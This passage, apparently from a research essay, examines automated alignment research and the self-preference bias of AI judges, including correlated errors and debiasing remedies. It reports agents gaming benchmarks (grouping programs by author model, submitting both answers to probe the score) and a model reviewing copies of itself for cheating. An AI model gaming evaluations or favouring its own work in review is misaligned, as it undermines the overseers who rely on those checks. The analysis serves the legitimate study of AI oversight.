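Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. No AI judge chose the winning method, so AI favoritism could not have affected the choice.

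In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Agents trained small models to do better on public benchmarks for each failure, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%, although the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. The best fixes also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen. In the full report, Anthropic (2026) responds to Bowkis and colleagues by name, arguing that automated research is dangerous because human judgment is flawed, and that in this work an objective benchmark measures whether a fix succeeds.

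That is a good answer for the research it covers, but a benchmark can only show how well a method does on that benchmark. Wen and colleagues tried to make their tasks hard to game, and the agents still found tricks that nobody on the team had predicted. On one task, predicting whether programs were correct, an agent grouped the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Another trick was to submit both possible answers to a question and see which one raised the score. The team caught and disqualified such entries. When they tried one of the best legitimate methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

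Anthropic doesn't present these problems as typical. Its summary of the first study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the company chose the problem because it has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. It adds that the bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them, and that people need to inspect both the results and the methods. The August report, in a section titled "Are we measuring the right things?", says that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the team didn't test whether the improvements survive long further training.

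Carlsmith draws a similar line, sorting research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology, people interpret experiments, and new experiments can show that their interpretations are wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people rely mostly on thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part first and then using the automated research to test ways of evaluating the rest. But judging from many experiments whether a model is safe is partly conceptual.

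The first claim therefore holds for a limited but important share of the work. Someone has to decide which benchmark to trust, what a result implies for a much more capable model, and whether the combined evidence is enough. There are far fewer of these decisions than experiments, so people could in principle keep making them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to gradually take over these decisions too, including the design of new metrics.

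### Does the volume of work force AI review?

To find out whether its agents had cheated in the August study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of their work. The reviewer found attempts at cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the model was checking copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewer caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

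People don't have to read everything. A run of 150 attempts usually produces only one or two methods that anyone wants to use, and Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. Carlsmith also notes that human review need not delay the work, since agents could keep working while people read the results as they arrive and step in when something looks wrong.

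This works well when a program picks the finalists, as it did in Anthropic's studies. When nothing can be scored automatically, an AI has to pick them, and people see only what it selected. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in safety assessments, having an agent select a few key papers spares people from combining hundreds of results but requires them to trust its judgment of which papers matter. People can therefore still review some of the work when there is too much to read, but they depend on AI for the first cut, where a preference for a certain kind of work would most affect what they read.

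### Do reviewers share the authors' tastes and errors?

Copies of one model have the same weights, training data and training history, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their mistakes to be more alike than those of different people. Some of this similarity shows in the ideas they choose. When Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress. Giving each a different starting point, even a vague one, largely solved the problem. In the August study, 98% of the methods agents proposed against sycophancy used the same published technique.

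Shared assumptions can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose people initially put the chance that a new model is scheming at 50%. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same untested assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Each paper could be sound if the assumption holds, so a reviewer that makes the same assumption would have no reason to object to any of them.

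Models may also share a bias against null results. Bao and colleagues found that scientists hypothesized the absence of an expected effect in 0.8% of papers, and that every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. In alignment research, one of the most useful conclusions a reviewer can reach is that a safety method has no effect. A group of authors and reviewers that seldom considers this possibility would tend to approve methods that do nothing.

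Human scientists share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so Carlsmith asks whose standards an AI would be meeting if it worked at the level of top human experts. An AI reviewer can be useful even if it shares some errors with others, and InsightPro's result suggests that the best AI reviewers match expert opinion about as well as another expert would.

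AI review makes research less reliable if it misses errors that human reviewers would have caught. There is good reason to expect this when the same model is both author and reviewer, since GPT-5 tends to approve its own faulty code. None of the studies described here measured whether this happens in alignment research.

### Does selection favor overrated work?

Choosing by an imperfect score is still much better than choosing at random, and that is the best reply to the fourth claim. But it also leads people to expect too much of the winner. Suppose a judge's score is an idea's true quality plus an unrelated error, with both following a bell curve. If r is the correlation between score and quality, the top-scoring idea out of n has, on average,

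true quality = r · mₙ, and overrating = (1/r − r) · mₙ,

where mₙ is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The table uses 0.59 for r, as if Astra's correlation with the experts were its correlation with true quality. The units are standard deviations of quality.

| Ideas to choose from | True quality of the winner, above average | Amount by which the judge overrates it |
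|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

With more candidates, the winner gets better, but the amount by which it is overrated grows by a larger amount. This happens even without favoritism. Wen and colleagues' agents did something similar with an objective score when they trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and built on it.

A second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first one's can correct much of this. On average, that reviewer would score the winner at its true quality, and the developer would see that the first score was too high. A reviewer with the same errors would confirm the inflated score. Shared tastes and errors therefore do more harm after selection than before it, because the errors are concentrated in the selected work.

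How much overrating matters depends on how people use the score. If they only want to pick the most promising of 100 training methods to try next, overrating does little harm. As in training, it can change which candidate wins only if it varies between candidates, as it would if the judge favored polished presentation. If people take the score as an estimate of how safe something is, overrating could mislead them badly.

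### Does the chosen work shape the next models?

In August, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions. The best one, chosen by benchmark scores rather than AI opinions, needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic treats this as an early sign that automated alignment training could soon become practical, though the method used for the released model did not come from this experiment.

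To go unnoticed, a mistaken result also has to keep working after someone adopts it. The method that looked good on small models went no further once it brought no clear gain on Sonnet 4. Science in general corrects itself this way. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to help, since companies want reliable AI research in many fields and have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

This protection is weaker for safety research than for most other research. When a method for making models faster doesn't work, the developer finds out and tries something else. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that if a study wrongly concludes that a model isn't scheming, the developer may release the model before anyone discovers the mistake. Carlsmith agrees that developers may not get a second try after an error in a safety case.

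A poor test is more dangerous than a poor training method, because a good test should give the poor method a low score, while a poor test can make many later methods look good. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will carry over into all the research that relies on it. In the two Anthropic studies, people chose the measures and agents competed to improve their scores on them. As long as people keep choosing the measures, a biased reviewer can waste effort and let some bad methods through, but it can't easily change the standard by which the next model is judged.

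## Does the effect grow with capability?

Developers replace their judges as better models appear, so it matters whether self-preference fades or grows as models improve. Published studies point both ways, partly because they answer four different questions:

1. Do stronger models prefer their own answers more often?
2. Is that preference more often justified?
3. Are they more likely to favor their own answer when it is wrong?
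4. Do the errors that remain cost more?

The answers can differ. In an invented example, a model compares each of its answers with a rival's, and the rival is right whenever the model is wrong.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of favoring its own wrong answer | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful verdicts, as a share of all questions | 15% | 8% |
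| Errors the model rejects, as a share of all questions | 15% | 2% |

Harmful verdicts, in which the judge backs its own wrong answer, fall by almost half in the later version. But when the later version does answer wrongly, it rejects its answer only one time in five, compared with one in two before.

Harmful verdicts can't outnumber the model's errors, so a model that is wrong 10% of the time gives harmful verdicts at most 10% of the time, however biased it is. For the total harm to grow in this example, the average harmful verdict would have to do nearly twice as much harm as before.

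### Questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the first three questions on tasks whose answers a program could check: 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks. The judges were 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven comparison models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers also counted a tie if the judge picked a different answer when the order changed.

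Stronger models picked their own answers more often. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer in 1.7% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-72B in 55.2%. On all three tasks, the correlation across the 11 judges between a model's accuracy and how often it picked its own answers was about 0.8. Some of this trend probably reflects stronger judges being more consistent, since a weak judge that keeps picking whichever answer comes first produces only ties.

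The preference was also more often justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 97% of the time on math, compared with 52% for Llama-3.2-3B. But this measure rises as a model's answers improve, even if its judging doesn't. A judge that always picked its own answer would score 90% if its answer was correct in 90% of the pairs. Against GPT-4o, which was much harder to beat than the other rivals, the 72B model's preference for its own answers was justified only 45% of the time on MMLU and 40% on code.

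Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that models that gave better answers were more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, but this result has the same problem. On code, the 72B version of Qwen identified the correct answer 91% of the time against Mistral-7B but only 42% of the time against GPT-4o. The 7B version was correct 64% of the time against GPT-4o.

The most worrying result is that when the judge was wrong and its rival was right, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own answer in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on MMLU, compared with 57% and 54% for the 3B version. The pattern was weaker for code, and the Llama models showed little increase with size on mathematics. The researchers interpret the trend as overconfidence that could become a safety problem.

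These percentages are simple averages over the seven rivals, and the results for individual rivals on MMLU look quite different.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Favors its own wrong answer, average over all rivals | Against Llama-3.2-1B | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 54% | 43% | 59% |
| 7B | 64% | 98% | 14% |
| 14B | 68% | 98% | 31% |
| 32B | 76% | 98% | 27% |
| 72B | 74% | 100% | 21% |

Against GPT-4o, the effect does not increase steadily with the judge's size. When a 1-billion-parameter rival gets a question right that a 72-billion-parameter judge gets wrong, the rival may have guessed and may explain its answer poorly. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct would then have some reason to prefer its own. As the judges grew and the rivals stayed the same, more of the comparisons were probably of this kind. The average therefore mixes a growing bias with a growing gap between the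 judge and its rivals.

### Telling favoritism from guessing

On open-ended requests, however, the effect seems to shrink as capability grows. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured how much each Qwen model overstated its own win rate. The 0.5B model overstated it by 41.7 points and the 14B model by 2.1, so they recommended larger models as judges.

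Random judging would produce a similar result. If a tiny model's answers should win 8% of the time but it picks them 50% of the time by chance, it overstates its win rate by 42 points without any favoritism.

Roytburg and colleagues' control can separate the two because it compares how often a judge votes for its own worse answer with how often it votes for another model's worse answer to the same question. They applied it to the answers Chen, Wang and colleagues released.

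| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and treated all authors alike. The 32B judge made far fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to prefer a worse answer when it had written the answer itself. So larger judges make fewer mistakes in their own favor, but favoritism causes a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

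The excess also grew with model size on MMLU, where the correct answers are known, rising from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for the 72B version. About half of this rise came from the larger judge rejecting more of other models' wrong answers, and the rest from it rejecting fewer of its own. Among Llama models, the excess rose from −12.6 points at 3B to +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. But Gemma's larger model showed no significant excess on MMLU, and none of the Llama models showed any on mathematics.

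Multiplying these rates by the number of wrong answers gives a rough total. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen, the number of wrong answers in the MMLU test fell from 111 to 50, and the expected number of votes for them fell from 59 to 31. Favoritism accounted for about 11 of those votes with the 7B model and about 10 with the 72B model, so nearly all of the drop in votes was in ordinary mistakes.

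A strong model's wrong answers may also be more convincing than the weaker models' answers that replaced them, and preferring them for that reason would look like favoritism. Using replacements only from models of similar accuracy gave consistent but noisier results. This is the best evidence that bias grows with capability, though it comes from models released in 2024.

### Longer reasoning

In the experiments so far, the judges gave only a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues also let them reason step by step before giving a verdict, and tested versions trained to reason at length. The table shows how often two of the judges favored their own wrong answers on each task.

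| Judge and task | Verdict only | Step by step | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, mathematics | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen 32B, MMLU | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen 32B, code | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 70B, mathematics | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| Llama 70B, code | 44% | 35% | 9% |

The improvement was greatest for code and smallest for MMLU, where recall often matters more than reasoning. The long-reasoning judges were separately trained models, so the last column reflects differences in training as well as in reasoning length.

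When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, step-by-step reasoning no longer consistently reduced self-preference, and some Qwen models showed more of it when they reasoned this way. A judge that works through a problem can find the right answer and so make fewer mistakes about anyone's work. That would lower the rates in the table even if its favoritism stayed the same.

On open-ended requests, reasoning models are not clearly less biased either. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The non-reasoning version overstated its own win rate by 2.6 points, and the two reasoning versions overstated theirs by 4.8 and 0.6. These differences are too small to show a trend.

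### When the answers are equally good

The study by Yang and colleagues is the main evidence on newer judges. Its 20 models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

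Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. The researchers measured

β = P(picks its own answer) − P(picks a given answer when neither is its own),

counting a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a β of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored those of others and three were close to neutral.

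To measure judging skill, the researchers used 100 pairs of answers per judge, with a gap of at least 2.5 points in each pair. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Neither judging skill nor the quality of a model's own answers predicted a smaller bias. For example, DeepSeek V3-0324 and the later V3.2 both picked the better answer in 82% of the pairs, but their β values were +2.4 and +22.6, respectively.

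Skilled judges had larger biases in both directions, averaging about 13 points in size, compared with 8 for the other seven judges. The way bias was measured may explain part of this difference. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and picked other models' answers in both orders just as rarely, so its β was almost bound to be near zero.

Some of the biases may also have nothing to do with authorship. The baseline averages over other models' answers, so it doesn't account for how much judges like a particular model's style. If most judges pass over Claude's answers in favor of equally good ones, Claude would have a negative β even if it judged its own answers the same way those judges do. The study therefore gives good evidence that better judges are not automatically more neutral, but weaker evidence about which models favor their own work.

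Other comparisons find large differences between models. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting biased judges, reports self-preference from −38% to +90% on one set of difficult requests. For judges that assess both images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, but little in GPT-4o.

Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend choosing a judge that performs well at the task itself, while Yang and colleagues warn that how well a model answers is a poor guide to how fairly it judges. The recommendation is right when one answer is clearly better and skill matters most, but the warning applies when the answers are nearly equal, because skill then helps little and bias can decide the verdict. Training may produce more of these close comparisons as a policy improves, because fewer of its responses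 are obviously bad.

### Whether the remaining errors cost more

Most tests count a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling as one error each. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions and graded their errors by severity. The scale went up to 4, with the top scores given to confident fabrication. Among severe errors, larger models had a higher proportion of the very worst ones. In the human ratings of 11 models, the drop in error frequency as severity rose was less steep for larger models (the correlation between size and steepness was −0.86).

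The evidence is weak, though. With AI ratings, the relationship mostly disappeared after Wang controlled for the overall error rate. It reversed when the calculation included all errors instead of only severe ones. By the paper's formula, this means that larger models' errors were milder on average. The test also left out reasoning models and leading commercial models.

A model can make fewer severe errors even when a larger share of its errors are severe. If its total errors fall from 300 to 100 and the severe share rises from 10% to 20%, its severe errors fall from 30 to 20.

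The harm an error does depends even more on how people use the verdict. The same mistake does little harm when a judge ranks two summaries, but it could do a great deal when the judge helps decide whether to release a model. Developers are likely to give more capable judges more consequential work, so the harm per error could rise even if the errors did not change.

### The case for growth

The argument that the problem will grow has three main premises: stronger models recognize their own text better, their mistakes are more alike, and fewer people can check their work.

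The evidence on recognition is mixed and comes mostly from older models. G. and Lindsey found that larger models reacted more strongly to their own text. They also found that in one model, OLMo 3, the reaction appeared when the model learned to act as an assistant, and that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks later strengthened it. Future models could therefore react more strongly because of how developers train them, whatever their size. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested in 2025 could barely name the author of a text. Nobody has shown that a stronger reaction causes more favoritism.

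There is better evidence that models' mistakes become more similar as capability grows, but it also comes from older models. Goel and colleagues found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same when it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer. The questions could explain part of this. A weak model may choose any of three wrong options, while a strong one may have ruled out two of them, so two strong models that both err will tend to choose the same option. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Whatever the cause, a judge that shares these errors and has no answer key would miss them.

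Studies from 2026 confirm that current models tend to fail on the same questions, but they don't test whether this increases with capability. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Some of these failures could come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

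*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, turns the growth argument into a model. In the model, total error shrinks as capability rises, but the share of that error common to all AI systems grows. The growing share is an assumption of the model, not a result.

Even if mistakes do become more alike, there may be fewer shared ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

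p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both error rates fall from 30% to 10% while ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Shared errors fall from 15.3% to 6.4% of false claims, but the share of one model's errors that the other also makes rises from 51% to 64%. This is the same pattern as in the opening example, and it doesn't require any favoritism.

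Gorbett and colleagues observed part of this in 15 open-weight models. Reading a model's internal signals instead of its written answer cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The models' errors remained at least as correlated as before, so the entire gain came from greater accuracy.

None of these studies measures whether fewer people can check the work as models become more capable, which depends on people as well as models. It is plausible for specialized or very long work. Chen, Wei and colleagues note that the complexity that makes AI oversight necessary also makes it hard to get human answers to test the judges against. The volume of work is already a separate problem. Anthropic's experts, for example, read only a small part of the material that its AI judges score.

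### The case against growth

The opposing argument also has three premises: better models judge better, recent models respond little to authorship labels, and the best judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Evidence from both older and newer models suggests that more capable models judge better. Chen, Wei and colleagues found this in the 2024 generation, despite the problem with weak rivals. The comparisons of research proposals and ideas described earlier suggest that the trend has continued, because Gemini 3 Pro agreed with experts more than GPT-4o did, and GPT-6 Astra roughly matched a human expert. But a judge can agree closely with experts and still favor its own work, so these results are stronger evidence of better judgment than of neutrality.

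The evidence on labels is also recent. Anthropic's results are mostly reassuring, but they don't show a steady decline. The effect returned in Opus 4.7 and again in Mythos 5.1 after earlier models had shown little or none. Other researchers found a clear average label effect across ten current models. Earlier work described in *UDA* found that showing real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones. Small label effects are therefore weak evidence of how a strong judge treats its own work when no names are shown.

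In the study of medical answers, all eight 2026 models favored their own work even with the names hidden, so capability has not eliminated the preference. It is less clear whether capability increases the preference. The preference was far stronger in GPT-5.6 Sol than in the small Qwen 3.8 27B, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was much closer to Qwen's, and these models also differ in developer and training.

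The most useful next test would apply Roytburg and colleagues' control to several sizes or generations of current models from the same developer. The test becomes harder to run as models improve, because the control can use only questions that the judge gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B yielded only 20 such cases on MATH-500. For a model that errs 2% of the time, researchers would need 2,500 questions to get 50 cases. They could use harder questions, but reliable answers to those are scarcer and cost more to obtain.

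## What makes a judge independent, and which remedies help

Developers have to choose judges now, even though it is unclear whether favoritism grows with capability. The usual advice is to pick a judge that is independent of the model that wrote the text. For training and auditing, this means a judge whose errors are uncorrelated with that model's. Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee this.

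### When errors coincide

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are faulty, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of all answers. If the judge's errors are uncorrelated with the model's, it approves one in five faulty answers. If the correlation is 0.39, it approves about half of them. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how many faulty answers it approves.

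The figure of 0.39 is the average correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. That paper uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The table applies it to three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time and decide by majority vote. It assumes that all three give the same verdict, right or wrong, on a share ρ of the questions and err separately on the rest.

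| Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |

Taking the majority vote of three judges cuts the error rate almost in half if their errors are independent, but doesn't help if they always err together. When their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the vote still helps, but all three judges are wrong together about ten times as often as independent judges would be. Adding more judges would not solve this, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

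When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. They were judging whether one sentence follows from another, and "wrong" meant differing from the majority of 100 people. Many items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

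### Hiding or disguising the author

Removing names takes almost no effort and eliminates the label effect, but it doesn't eliminate any other kind of favoritism. A judge can still respond to its own style unless someone changes the wording.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising who wrote an answer reduces a judge's preference for its own work. Models read long passages, chose one of four answers to a question and gave a reason. Judges then compared two models' answers. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, and had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

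This small change made judges somewhat more likely to pick the correct answer. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the swap and found no difference in quality. The swap can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is correct. When cases in which the judge's own answer was correct are included, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3.

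In the next test, each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This made the judges less accurate. With no difference in style, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which was their own wrong answer. Disguising the author therefore addresses bias from judges recognizing their own work or preferring familiar wording, but not bias from shared errors.

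The remedies may also have had less favoritism to correct than it seemed. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading test. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no excess. However, Mahbub and Feng found that judges reacted more strongly to synonym swaps in their own answers than in other models' answers, which is hard to explain if authorship makes no difference.

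Restyling is easier to verify for code because a program can confirm that the new version gives the same output. After restyling, Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one 50% of the time, up from 39%. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 37%.

During training, a developer could have the judge score a neutral rewrite of each response instead of the original. This would remove the reward for using phrases the judge favors, but also the reward for writing well, so the developer would need to reward style separately.

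### Judges from other families

Using a judge from a different model family than the one being evaluated prevents it from favoring its own or its family's text. It doesn't remove the preference for AI-written text that models from many companies share, and it reduces shared errors less than one might hope.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the difference was only about 0.05, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A developer should therefore measure the correlation on questions with known answers instead of inferring it from which companies made the judges.

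The two papers also differ on whether a mixed panel beats its best member. The 21 judge configurations in the shopping study were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single member. The nine-judge panel roughly tied with its best member on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But a developer without an answer key can't identify the best judge, so a panel is still a reasonable choice.

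Judges can also make the same errors because they follow the same instructions or see the same evidence. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia search 15,600 company reports for numerical conditions attached to loans. Two other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full and found 16 that contained such a condition although the first four had all reported none. All 16 misses came from rules the four models shared, such as which passages they saw or which clauses the prompt asked for, so replacing one of the models with a fifth under the same rules would not have helped. An outside judge therefore needs its own instructions and its own access to the evidence.

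### Changing the judge from the inside

A developer with access to a judge's internal workings can try to remove the bias directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* with steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations when it judges. One of their methods computes the vector as the difference between the model's average activations over biased verdicts and over unbiased ones. Another finds the vector by optimization.

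The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three unrelated models decided which summary was better. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original verdict when no names were shown during steering.

| Original verdict | Averaged vector | Optimized vector | DPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly chose its own summary | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Rightly chose its own summary | 87% | 47% | 11% |
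| Rightly chose the other summary | 23% | 50% | 8% |

The 97% is the paper's headline result. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference reversed none of these wrong verdicts. But a method that reverses most verdicts in the judge's own favor, whether right or wrong, replaces a bias toward the judge's own work with a bias against it.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the judge was right 80 times, choosing its own answer in 55 of those cases and its rival's in 25. It wrongly chose its own answer 15 times. At the rates in the table, the optimized vector would correct about 15 wrong verdicts but reverse about 38 right ones, leaving 56 correct. The averaged vector would leave only 41 correct. DPO training would correct about 7 and reverse about 8, so the total would barely change, but the judge's own answers would get fewer undeserved wins.

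These results come from one small model and one task, but they show that a remedy needs testing on the judge's correct verdicts as well as its biased ones. Another remedy, longer reasoning, reduces mistakes more reliably than it reduces favoritism.

### Checks by a program

Tests and proof checkers avoid every kind of favoritism described so far, because their results don't depend on wording or authorship. Running the tests would have caught every failure that GPT-5 missed when it judged its own programs.

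*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need fixed checks of this kind alongside an AI judge. Its evidence is limited to one model family and single runs.

Programmed checks can be wrong too, and their errors affect every model alike. In Gun's study, all four models correctly found one loan condition in a sentence that ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number in the middle, so an automatic rule could not match them to the report and discarded them. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they needed.

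### Correcting scores with human labels

Another approach is to leave the judge as it is and correct its scores afterward. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same models judge them. In simplified form, their statistical model is

judge's score = judge effect + β · human score + γ · [own answer] + λ · [relative's answer] + error,

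where each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The term β measures how closely the judge follows human ratings, γ is the extra credit for its own work and λ is the extra credit for its relatives' work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favored themselves and their families, while Llama 3 8B underrated itself.

A developer can correct the scores by subtracting the bias term, γ or λ, where it applies. This can change a leaderboard's rankings, because the bias was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it has no effect on training when every candidate response comes from the same policy, because a bonus added equally to all of them already cancels out.

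The human ratings are essential because one judge's comparisons cannot separate quality from bias, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. If a judge often picks longer answers, those answers may be better, or the judge may prefer length. If we score every long answer one point higher in quality and the judge's preference for length one point lower, we predict exactly the same choices. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons therefore didn't help. The same applies to any fixed feature of a text, including having an AI author.

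The tests corrected for judges' preference for wordy answers, not for self-preference. The correction helped several cheap judges find the best answers, made no difference for the strongest judges, and hurt results on tasks where longer answers were better. With ten or more trusted labels, the researchers could usually tell whether a correction would help.

Estimating how often a policy's answers are good takes many more labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a common method, prediction-powered inference:

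corrected rate = judge's approval rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labeled sample,

where a verdict is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half of all answers are good. It will approve 60% of them. The labeled sample should show that it is about 10 points too generous, which brings the estimate down to 50%.

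To get within five points either way with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 290 human labels with the judge and about 380 without it, so the judge saves only about a quarter of the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half the labels. With very few human labels, the corrected estimate can be worse than one made without the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 labels for its software.

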